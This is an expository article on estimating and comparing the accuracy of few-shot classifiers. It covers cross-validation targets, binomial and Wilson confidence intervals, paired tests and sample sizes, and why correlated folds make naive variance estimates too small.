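# Cross-validation, confidence intervals and significance tests for few-shot classifiers, and how they mislead

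## What does the accuracy of a few-shot classifier estimate?

A few-shot classifier is a program that learns to sort items into classes from only a few labelled examples of each class. Researchers use such classifiers where labels are scarce, for instance in diagnosing rare diseases from medical images. They usually measure a classifier by its accuracy, the share of new items that it puts in the right class. They can't test it on every possible item, so they estimate its accuracy from the labelled examples they have. In few-shot work, they often have to use the same few examples for both training and testing.

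In few-shot classification, the number of classes is called the number of *ways*, and the number of labelled examples per class is called the number of *shots*. The classifier learns from a *support set*, and researchers test it on a *query set*. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026), like much of the literature, calls one such small task an *episode*. *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses episodes with five ways and five shots, giving 25 support images, and two query images per disease, giving ten. Each query image therefore accounts for ten percentage points of an episode's accuracy. Benchmarks avoid this coarseness by averaging over many episodes from one large dataset, but a laboratory with a single small dataset cannot do so.

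Few-shot classifiers come in two main forms. In one, researchers train an encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers (its features), on a large dataset of other classes and then freeze it. They then fit a small classifier to the features of the support set. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) uses a very simple one, the nearest class mean, which averages the features of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the closest average. In the other form, a researcher writes the labelled examples and the new item into a language model's prompt and takes the model's output as the label. The model's parameters don't change, but different examples can still give a different classifier. For statistical purposes, both forms are procedures that take in labelled examples and return a classifier.

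### Ways of splitting the data

Suppose a laboratory has 50 labelled examples, 25 in each of two classes. In the simplest design, a single train-test split or hold-out, the laboratory sets aside ten examples at random, trains the classifier on the other 40, and counts how many of the ten it gets right. This takes little computation, but the measured accuracy depends heavily on which ten examples are in the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with figures constructed for teaching, in which 20 random splits with 18 test examples each give accuracies from 77.8% to 94.4%.

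K-fold cross-validation uses every example for testing. With K = 5, the laboratory

1. shuffles the 50 examples and divides them into five folds of ten;
2. trains a classifier on four folds and tests it on the fifth;
3. does the same four more times, with a different fold as the test set each time;
4. averages the five accuracies.

Many researchers stratify the folds, so that each has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. Repeated cross-validation runs the procedure several times with new random partitions. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K to the number of examples, so each fold is a single example and the laboratory trains 50 classifiers on 49 examples each. Repeated hold-out, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws a new random split each time, so some examples land in the test set more often than others.

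| Design, with 50 examples | Classifiers trained | Training examples for each | Times each example serves as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 40/10 | 1 | 40 | once for ten examples, never for the rest |
| 5-fold | 5 | 40 | once |
| 5-fold, repeated 10 times | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 50 | 49 | once |
| 20 random splits, 40/10 | 20 | 40 | varies, 4 on average |

Repeating cross-validation makes the result depend less on one arbitrary shuffle, but it does not add data. After ten repetitions, the laboratory's 500 item-level results still come from 50 examples. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) separate the variance exactly into two parts. One comes from the random assignment to folds, which better designs can reduce. The other comes from the random sampling of the dataset and is the same for every design with the same training fraction.

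All these designs test classifiers trained on fewer examples than are available. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, show that the expected value of a cross-validation estimate depends only on the size of the training sets. Five-fold cross-validation of 50 examples therefore estimates the accuracy of training on 40, which is usually a little lower than that of training on 50, although a few algorithms, such as one-nearest-neighbour, do not reliably improve with more data. With five labelled examples per class, stratified five-fold cross-validation trains on four per class, so the result describes a 4-shot classifier rather than a 5-shot one.

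### The numbers that go with an accuracy

An estimate from few examples needs some statement of its uncertainty. The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in an estimate over repeated draws of the data. For the mean of n independent results with standard deviation s, it is

SE = s / √n.

A finished classifier that gets 40 of 50 fresh examples right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate. A 95% interval typically extends about two standard errors to each side, which here gives roughly 69% to 91%. The 95% describes the method rather than this one range, and means that over repeated draws of the data, a correct method produces ranges that contain the target 95% of the time. The percentage of ranges that actually contain the target is the *coverage*. The standard error formula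 requires independent results, and cross-validation results are not independent because each example also helps train the classifiers tested on the others.

When comparing classifiers, researchers usually report a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. They often call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The *false positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often a test finds a difference when none exists, and it should be 5% at that threshold. *Power* is how often the test detects a difference that does exist.

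Every one of these definitions presupposes a target. An interval can have correct coverage for one quantity and poor coverage for another.

### One model or the whole procedure

The laboratory with 50 examples could reasonably want to estimate either of two quantities. One is the accuracy of the particular classifier it trained on them. The other is the average accuracy of the classifiers its training procedure would produce, taken over all the datasets of 50 examples it might have collected from the same source. If a second laboratory gathered its own 50 examples and followed the same procedure, it would get a different classifier, perhaps a better one, but the average would be the same for both laboratories.

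Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, note that someone about to deploy a model cares most about the accuracy of that particular model, while a researcher comparing methods cares most about a method's average accuracy across training sets. With large training sets the two may be nearly equal. With a handful of examples per class there is reason to expect a wider gap, since a single odd example is a large share of the training data.

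K-fold cross-validation falls between them. It trains K classifiers, which are usually discarded before a final one is trained on the full dataset and never tested. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) therefore treats the result as a rating of the algorithm and not necessarily of the current model. Recent theory adds another target, the average performance of just the K classifiers that one run produced. O'Connell and Speiser point out that some authors derive intervals for this average, while others derive them for the procedure's average. A proof that an interval is valid applies to the target its author chose, so a reader interested in a different target can't assume the interval is valid for that one too.

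The "procedure" has to include every step that the data influenced. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, count random initialisation, the search for good settings and early stopping as parts of it, provided that these steps use only the training portion of each split. By the same logic, the procedure for a prompted language model includes the choice of examples and the wording of the prompt, if anyone tuned them on labelled data. Letting these steps use the test portion can inflate the accuracy. Baygin and colleagues construct a case with 60 random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. Selecting the features that look most predictive on the full dataset before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them afresh inside each training portion gives 51.7%, which is close to chance.

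### Which question is a researcher asking?

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished nine statistical questions, and the distinctions are still useful. Eight concern a single domain and differ in whether the subject is a classifier or an algorithm, whether the goal is to measure one or choose between two, and whether there is much data or little. The ninth is whether one algorithm beats another on new kinds of task, which Dietterich considered perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning.

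| Question within one domain | Much data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | Measure it on a separate test set | No direct answer; researchers ask about the algorithm instead |
| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | Compare them on a separate test set | No direct answer; researchers ask about the algorithms instead |
| How accurate are the classifiers that an algorithm produces? | Train on several disjoint training sets, test on one common test set | Cross-validation |
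| Which of two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | The same, with both algorithms | Cross-validation or other resampling, with a suitable test |

Dietterich gives an example of each need. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one classifier into it and wants that classifier to be accurate. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns to filter each user's junk mail ships an algorithm, which later produces classifiers on the customers' machines.

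Most papers that propose a few-shot method are like the junk-mail filter example, because they claim that one method works better than another when trained on a small set of new examples. If a paper tests this claim on only one small dataset, it belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. A hospital that wants to use one particular classifier is in the top row. A prompted language model can belong in either row. If a researcher fixed the prompt, including its examples, before looking at any other labels, the model with that prompt is a finished classifier. All the remaining labelled examples then form a separate test set, however small, and there is nothing to cross-validate. If the researcher instead draws new examples for the prompt from the training folds each time, the result describes the procedure.

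The right-hand column assumes that performance changes smoothly with the size of the training set. When data are scarce, researchers answer a question about one classifier by measuring how its algorithm performs when trained on slightly smaller sets. Dietterich states explicitly that this works only if the assumption holds. Researchers can check it on still smaller sets, but not at the full size.

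### What Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved

Statisticians had noticed for years that the cross-validation estimate correlates only weakly with the accuracy of the particular model. Bates and colleagues proved this for one case, linear regression by ordinary least squares, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and picks the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training data. They showed that, for a given set of features, the cross-validation estimate of prediction error (the counterpart of accuracy) is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error.

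The proof uses a classical result about least squares. When the noise is normal with constant variance, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, which are the parts of the outcomes that the fitted model leaves unexplained. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, because they determine how far its predictions lie from the truth. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. If we add a weighted sum of the features to each outcome, using the same weights for every example, the predictions for each held-out fold shift by the same amounts as the held-out outcomes, so every held-out error stays the same. The estimate is therefore independent of whether these data happened to yield an unusually accurate or inaccurate model.

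In the preprint of the same paper, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) illustrate this with a second dataset that has the same features but freshly drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on the second dataset, they argue, would estimate the error of the model fitted to the first just as well as cross-validation on the first.

Suppose that the features are normally distributed and that their number grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. Noise in the outcomes then contributes order 1/n to the variance of the fitted model's true error, while the draw of the features contributes only order 1/n². The average error for the given features is therefore close to the average over all datasets, and cross-validation estimates this overall average with a smaller mean squared error than it estimates the fitted model's true error. The same holds for the bootstrap and for a single split followed by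 refitting on all the data.

The cross-validation estimate can still be a reasonable guess for the model at hand. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports a simulation with 1,000 artificial datasets and a linear model, in which the cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors of the fitted models averaged 0.851. Each model's true error behaved roughly like the overall average plus independent noise. In this setting, cross-validation cannot estimate that noise, which makes one model better or worse than those fitted to the other datasets.

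But the theorem applies only when the relationship is truly linear, the noise is normal with constant variance, the measure is squared error, and the model is fitted without regularisation (a penalty that keeps the coefficients small). Ordinary least squares also requires at least as many examples as features. A few-shot classifier on frozen features typically has dozens of examples and hundreds of features, and it predicts classes. A prompted language model has no fitted coefficients. Even in linear regression, the difference between the targets shrinks as the dataset grows, if the number of features stays fixed.

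Outside the theorem, the only evidence comes from simulations, and they disagree. For logistic regression, a standard linear method for two classes, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the model's true error. The correlation was larger than for least squares, but the estimate was still slightly closer to the procedure's average error. With regularisation, the estimate weakly tracked the individual model's error. In *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) found that for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the estimate was closer to the error of the individual model than to the average. They suggest, but do not prove, that averaging over trees is the cause. The differences they report are all below one percentage point, which is small compared with the 5.7-point standard error in the example of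 50 test examples above. It is safest to read a few-shot classifier's cross-validated accuracy as an estimate of the procedure's average accuracy, unless it has been shown to identify good individual models for that kind of classifier.

Other splits of the data can also help estimate the accuracy of one particular model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's own held-out score with the average over many other splits, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. In simulations with 150 observations, the plain cross-validation average was closer to the model's true performance than its own score was whenever the held-out set was small. When the held-out set was large and the training set small, the model's own score was closer. The combination did about as well as the better of the two throughout. The models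 were regressions and a random forest, so the result applies to few-shot classifiers only by analogy. But a laboratory that has tested its model on ten examples is in a similar position, and the average over other splits is probably a better guide to that model's accuracy than its score on those ten.

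## How much can a small test set show even when its examples are independent?

In the simplest case, a finished classifier is tested, without cross-validation, on examples that were not used in training. Each example is drawn independently from the same source as the items the classifier will later label. The measured accuracy is still uncertain, because a different sample of test examples could have given a different figure.

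### The error of a single accuracy

Score each test example 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is θ, the score is 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ. Its mean is θ, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ).

The standard deviation s is the square root of this variance, so the standard error s / √n becomes

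SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / n).

This is the binomial standard error. Since θ is unknown, researchers usually substitute the measured accuracy. For 85% correct on 100 examples, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points, to each side of the measured accuracy.

| Test examples | 95% margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±22 points |
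| 20 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 5,000 | ±1 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where 100 examples give about ±10 points.

Test examples can depend on each other even without cross-validation, for instance when a dataset holds several scans of each patient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect with Anthropic's language models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H. If a classifier tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the precision of its measured accuracy depends more on the number of patients than on the number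 of scans.

### Seventeen correct out of twenty

Suppose a classifier gets 17 of 20 test examples right. The standard error is 8 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 69% to just over 100%, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Twenty results are too few for that approximation to work well when most of them are the same.

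One fault is that the formula computes the standard error as if the measured accuracy were the true one. With 20 examples, the standard error would be 10.7 points if the true accuracy were 64%, but only 5 points if it were 95%. A sensible interval should therefore extend further below 85% than above it, but the normal interval is symmetric. The fault is most obvious when the classifier gets every example right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

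The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply. It contains every θ for which the measured accuracy, a, lies within z = 1.96 of those standard errors:

(a − θ)² ≤ z² θ(1 − θ) / n.

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two ends of the interval:

[ a + z²/(2n) ± z √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 17 out of 20, they are 64% and 95%.

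| Correct out of 20 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 69% to 101% | 64% to 95% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Cutting the normal interval off at 100% doesn't fix its poor coverage. With a true accuracy of 85% and 20 test examples, its exact coverage is about 82%, against 98% for the Wilson interval. Most of the misses occur when the classifier gets 19 or 20 examples right, which happens in about 18% of test sets. The normal interval then lies above the true accuracy (for 19 correct, it starts at 85.4%).

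Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace the poor coverage to the number of correct answers being discrete, and skewed when the accuracy is far from 50%. Discreteness matters more for two-sided intervals. With 20 examples, only 21 scores are possible, and a tiny change in the true accuracy can put it outside the interval for one of them, so coverage drops by that score's entire probability. With 100 examples, the normal interval's coverage is 95.2% if the true accuracy is 89.4%, but 91.1% if it is 89.3%. Coverage can also fall as the test set grows. At a true accuracy of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 examples and 91.9% with 40, although 40 examples easily pass the textbook rule of expecting at least five or ten results of each kind.

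For 40 examples or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative that gives 65% to 96% for 17 correct out of 20. They advise against the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 62% to 97%, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage by being needlessly wide. The Wilson interval's coverage, however, can drop to about 84% when the true accuracy is extremely close to 0% or 100%.

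### The same fault in language model evaluations

Small test sets have become common again as language models have become too good for the large, easy ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined real results on a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics competition. In both, some normal-approximation confidence intervals extended beyond the range of possible scores and others had zero width.

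Bowyer and colleagues also simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy evenly from 0% to 100% and generating 200 datasets for each value. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results many times to see how much their average varies, also covered it too rarely. If the sample contains no errors, neither do the redraws, so a perfect score again gives an interval of zero width. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% coverage, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulation drew its accuracies in the same way, but when they drew them differently, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

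Miller recommends the normal interval and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. Miller's formulas assume many questions, so this advice conflicts only partly with the view of Bowyer and colleagues, who accept the formulas for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using them below a few hundred. They deliberately name no cut-off, because the number of questions needed depends on the accuracy and the kind of comparison.

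For a single accuracy, the choice of interval formula soon matters little as the test set grows. With 85 correct out of 100, the normal interval is 78% to 92% and the Wilson interval is 77% to 91%. Both are too wide to distinguish a good method from a slightly better one.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Suppose classifier A has a true accuracy of 85% and classifier B one of 78%. If a laboratory tests them on separate sets of n examples, the variance of the measured difference is the sum of the two variances. Testing both on the same examples usually gives a smaller one:

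Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when both classifiers tend to fail on the same items. A test set that happens to be hard then lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

With right-or-wrong scoring, the calculation becomes very simple. Items that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose that the two disagree on 17% of items:

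| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 73% | 12% |
| A wrong | 5% | 10% |

The difference is 12% − 5% = 7 points. If d is the share of items on which the classifiers disagree and δ is the true difference, the per-item variance of the difference is d − δ², which here is 0.17 − 0.0049 = 0.165. With separate test sets, the variance would be 0.299, almost twice as large.

Miller gives a formula for the number of test items needed, which for one answer per item is

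n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. In the example, n is about 265. With separate test sets, the laboratory would need about 480 items for each classifier, or 960 in all.

| True difference | Items if they disagree on 10% | on 17% | on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,470 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 530 | 930 |
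| 7 points | 150 | 265 | 470 |
| 10 points | 70 | 130 | 230 |

A laboratory has to guess both d and δ when it plans a study, so trying several values is worthwhile. Miller concludes from a similar calculation for a 3-point difference that new language model benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

With only 100 items, the power to detect the 7-point difference is about 40%. The most likely outcome is about 17 disagreements, with A right on 12 and B on five. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for two finished classifiers on the same items, compares the two kinds of disagreement in this way. With 17 disagreements, the difference is significant only if the split is at least 13 to 4, a gap of nine points.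 So a laboratory that gets a significant result in A's favour will overestimate A's lead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns of this exaggeration in underpowered experiments generally.

The normal approximation behind the sample-size formula is reasonable at 265 items, where about 45 disagreements are likely. With 20 items there would be only three or four disagreements, and the difference would not be significant even if they all favored the same classifier. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only Bayesian intervals for a paired difference had adequate coverage on small sets.

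Prompted language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the noise of sampling the questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

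That large gain depends on how much the answers to each question vary. In Miller's worked example, with question difficulty spread evenly, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of an accuracy by a third, and taking more can never cut it by more than two thirds. Averaging doesn't reduce the variance for a classifier that always gives the same answer to a given question, such as nearest class mean on frozen features. Ten answers to one question are still a single test item, and treating them as ten would make the interval too narrow.

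### How small the datasets are

By these calculations, many commonly used datasets are too small to establish differences of a few points. Eve and colleagues found in November 2026 that more than half of the most used 20% of datasets on OpenML, a public repository of machine learning datasets, had fewer than 1,000 examples. They also list widely cited small datasets. PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with more than 2,500 citations, has 1,000 expert-labelled examples. Four tasks in the language benchmark SuperGLUE have between 306 and 2,767 examples.

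These are mostly the sizes of whole datasets. A laboratory that holds out a fifth of PubMedQA's labelled questions tests on 200, which gives a margin of ±5 points at 85% accuracy. A fifth of the smallest SuperGLUE task is 61 examples, which gives a margin of ±9 points. Cross-validation tests on every example, but its results are not independent, so the simple formula does not apply.

These sets stay small partly because expert labels are expensive. CUAD, a collection of 510 legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to label, according to Bowyer and colleagues. Wang notes that the leading tests for AI agents are often small too, with fewer than 1,000 questions, and that Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, has fewer than 100. *evalci* (2026) points out that even with a few thousand items, a 2-point difference on a leaderboard is often within sampling noise.

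Card and colleagues found the same mismatch in GLUE, an older collection of language tests. They estimated that on its smallest test set, which has 147 items, a new model would need to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new best result on that set reported an average gain of 1.7 points over their baselines.

Brain imaging offers an earlier warning, and one that concerns cross-validation directly. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected the sample sizes of 642 studies that made predictions from brain images and found a median of 89. Varoquaux then trained a simple linear classifier on simulated data, tuned so that its true accuracy was about 75%, and compared each cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Together with results on real brain images, the simulations led to these rough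 error bars for two-class problems:

| Examples in the dataset | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the cross-validated accuracy | ±15 points | ±10 points | ±6 points | ±3 points |

The bars run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors, so they cover 90% of them, and 95% intervals would be wider. For 100 independent results at 75% accuracy, the binomial formula gives a 90% interval of ±7 points. Varoquaux calls this the best case because it leaves out correlations between examples and the variation from training the classifier. That variation is harder to allow for in cross-validation because the folds share most of their training examples.

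## Why are cross-validation folds not independent, and what does that do to the variance?

The classifiers in K-fold cross-validation learn from nearly the same data, so their K accuracies are not independent measurements, even though the test folds have no examples in common. Any two training sets share K − 2 of their K − 1 folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, that is 8/9 of each training set, so with 50 examples, two training sets of 45 have 40 examples in common. If those 40 happen to be unusually clear cases, both classifiers will tend to do well.

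Each test fold also helps train the classifiers for the other folds. Suppose an expert mislabelled one of the 50 examples in a ten-fold cross-validation. That example will probably count as an error in its own fold, and it is also in the training sets of the other nine classifiers, so one bad label can lower the accuracy in all ten folds. Fold results can be correlated even when the training sets don't overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet point out in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that the two results in two-fold cross-validation are correlated because each half of the data is the training set for one classifier and the test set for the other.

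### The variance of an average over correlated folds

Let s² be the variance of one fold's accuracy over repeated draws of the data, and let r be the between-fold correlation. If the folds have equal size and the order of the examples makes no difference to the learner, symmetry guarantees that s² is the same for every fold and r is the same for every pair. (A prompted language model can be sensitive to the order of the examples in its prompt, so the laboratory would have to shuffle them.)

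The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = s² [1/K + r(K − 1)/K].

Nadeau and Bengio derived the equivalent formula for repeated random splits in 2003. As Eve and colleagues note, it requires only a common variance and a common covariance, so it holds for any learner and any performance measure.

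If r is zero, the formula reduces to the familiar s²/K, and the naive interval is correct. If r is positive, the naive calculation goes wrong twice. It leaves out the second term, and it also underestimates s². Researchers estimate s² from the spread of the K accuracies around their own mean, but anything that raises or lowers all the folds together moves the mean by the same amount and drops out of the spread. The expected sum of squared deviations from the mean is

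K s² − K Var(mean) = (K − 1)(1 − r) s².

Dividing by K − 1 gives a sample variance that averages s²(1 − r), so the naive estimate of the variance of the mean averages s²(1 − r)/K.

With K = 10 folds, a correlation of r = 0.1 between fold accuracies, and a variance of s² for each fold's accuracy, the true variance of the mean is 0.19 s². The naive estimate, which treats the folds as independent, averages 0.09 s². The naive standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(0.19/0.09), or about 1.45. If the fold accuracies are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval using this standard error would cover the procedure's average accuracy only about 85% of the time.

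| Between-fold correlation r | Factor by which the standard error is too small, 5 folds | 10 folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 3.32 |

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, expresses the same loss as an effective number of folds, K / (1 + (K − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the folds' generalisation gaps (the difference between each classifier's true and measured error). Ten folds with r = 0.1 are equivalent to about 5.3 independent folds, and ten folds with r = 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. Because r is defined on the gaps, a correlation between observed accuracies is not necessarily the right value to use.

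### Why one run cannot reveal the correlation

Correcting the standard error requires knowing r, but a single run provides only two relevant quantities for estimating three unknowns: the procedure's average accuracy, s² and r. The mean of the fold accuracies estimates the average accuracy. Their sample variance estimates s²(1 − r), which can be the same for a small s² with no correlation as for a large s² with a strong one.

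Suppose ten folds have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The naive standard error of their mean is 12/√10, or 3.8 points. The true standard error depends on a correlation that the laboratory can't see:

| If r is | then s is | and the true standard error is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.1 | 12.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 17.0 points | 12.6 points |

Repeating cross-validation with new partitions doesn't help either. The spread between repetitions reflects only the noise from assigning examples to folds, which O'Connell and Speiser show is usually a negligible part of the total variance in large samples. Dividing the spread across 100 repetitions by √100 gives a tiny standard error that measures only this noise.

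### Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem

Item-level results contain more information than fold averages, so they might seem to offer a way out. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that they don't. By the same symmetry argument, the covariances among all n item-level results take only three values:

- σ², the variance of a single result;
- ω, the covariance between two results in the same fold, which arises because the same classifier produced both;
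- γ, the covariance between two results in different folds, which arises from the overlapping training sets and from each test fold's part in training the other classifiers.

With m examples in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

Var = (1/n) σ² + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

With 50 examples and five folds, the weights are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. The weight on γ is 40 times the weight on σ², so even a tiny covariance between folds can change the variance a lot. Suppose the accuracy is 80%, which makes σ² equal to 0.16, and the correlation between any two item-level results is 0.02. The true standard error is then 8.0 points, while the naive one is about 5.6. This item-level correlation corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.17 between fold accuracies.

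An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated draws of the data equals the quantity it estimates. The theorem is that no estimator computed from the held-out results of one cross-validation run is unbiased for the variance for every data distribution. The proof has three steps.

1. The variance depends only on products of two results. An estimator that also used single results, or products of three or more, would have an average that depends on quantities with no part in the variance. Only weighted sums of products of two results remain as candidates.
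2. The average of such a product is a covariance plus μ², where μ is the mean result. Because of the symmetry, the average of any candidate must have the form a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).
3. For this to equal the variance whatever the values of σ², ω and γ, the weights must be a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n. For μ² to cancel, they must also satisfy a + b + c = 0. But these three weights add up to 1, so no choice of a, b and c works.

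The same contradiction appears with leave-one-out, where each fold has one example and ω drops out. If a researcher knew that γ was zero, the condition on c would disappear and an unbiased estimator would exist. This is the case when every classifier has its own fresh training set and test set, which isn't feasible when labels are scarce. The corrected resampled t-test instead assumes a value for the between-fold correlation.

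The theorem doesn't rule out an estimator with a small bias for a particular learner and kind of data. But Bengio and Grandvalet also showed that γ can range from slightly below zero to σ², so no estimator is guaranteed to have a small bias in general.

They measured the three components in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, using linear regression with 30 features and squared error. γ contributed much of the variance in small samples, but in large samples almost all of it came from σ², because the fitted models hardly differed. When about 5% of the examples were outliers, however, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per feature. Few-shot classifiers have far fewer examples per feature, although a simple classifier on good frozen features may be more stable than this regression.

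*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) reports simulations in which two practical estimators, one based on nested cross-validation, sometimes greatly overestimated the true variance and sometimes greatly underestimated it. Both failed to capture the variance due to the fitted model's dependence on its training set, which was the largest component.

### Each example's two roles

The covariance γ combines the effects of overlapping training sets and of test examples that also train other classifiers. O'Connell and Speiser separated these effects in November 2026 by following individual examples. Each example affects the cross-validation estimate in a testing role, when it is held out and its own result is counted, and in a training role, when it changes the results of the classifiers it helps train.

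An example's *testing influence* is its average result when held out, taken over all the training sets that might have produced the classifier. Its *training influence* is the change it makes to the expected accuracy of a classifier trained on it, multiplied by the size of the training set. A mislabelled example scores low on both, while a typical one is easy to classify and helps the classifier slightly.

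In K-fold cross-validation, every example has the same total weight, 1/n, in each role. The variance is therefore

Var = (V + T + 2C)/n + joint effects,

where V is the variance of the testing influence, T is the variance of the training influence and C is the covariance between them. The first part is the *first-order* variance. The joint effects arise when two or more examples together change the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. With these terms included, the identity is exact for any number of examples. They can only add to the variance, so the first-order part is a lower bound.

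The naive formula divides the variance of the item-level results by n. This estimates V/n but omits (T + 2C)/n, the first-order effect of retraining on different data. The omitted term is often positive, which makes the naive interval too narrow. If C is negative enough, the omitted term is negative and the interval is too wide.

O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity by simulating 100,000 datasets of 250, 500 or 1,000 examples, using a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby examples. For the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, the omitted term made up 45% of the first-order variance, so a naive standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.35. The first-order formula differed from the measured variance by up to 23%, and adding the joint effects of pairs reduced the difference to within 6%. With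 50 examples, joint effects could be a larger share of the variance.

### When the omitted term vanishes

The naive formula is correct to first order when the learner minimises a smooth loss and the researcher reports that same loss. An example is fitting logistic regression by maximum likelihood and reporting the log-loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

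If a model has settings that minimise a smooth expected loss, the slope there is zero, so a small change ε in those settings raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε². A single example in a training set of m moves the fitted model by about 1/m, so it changes the expected loss by only about 1/m². The training influence is this change multiplied by m, so it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. T and C shrink with it, leaving only V.

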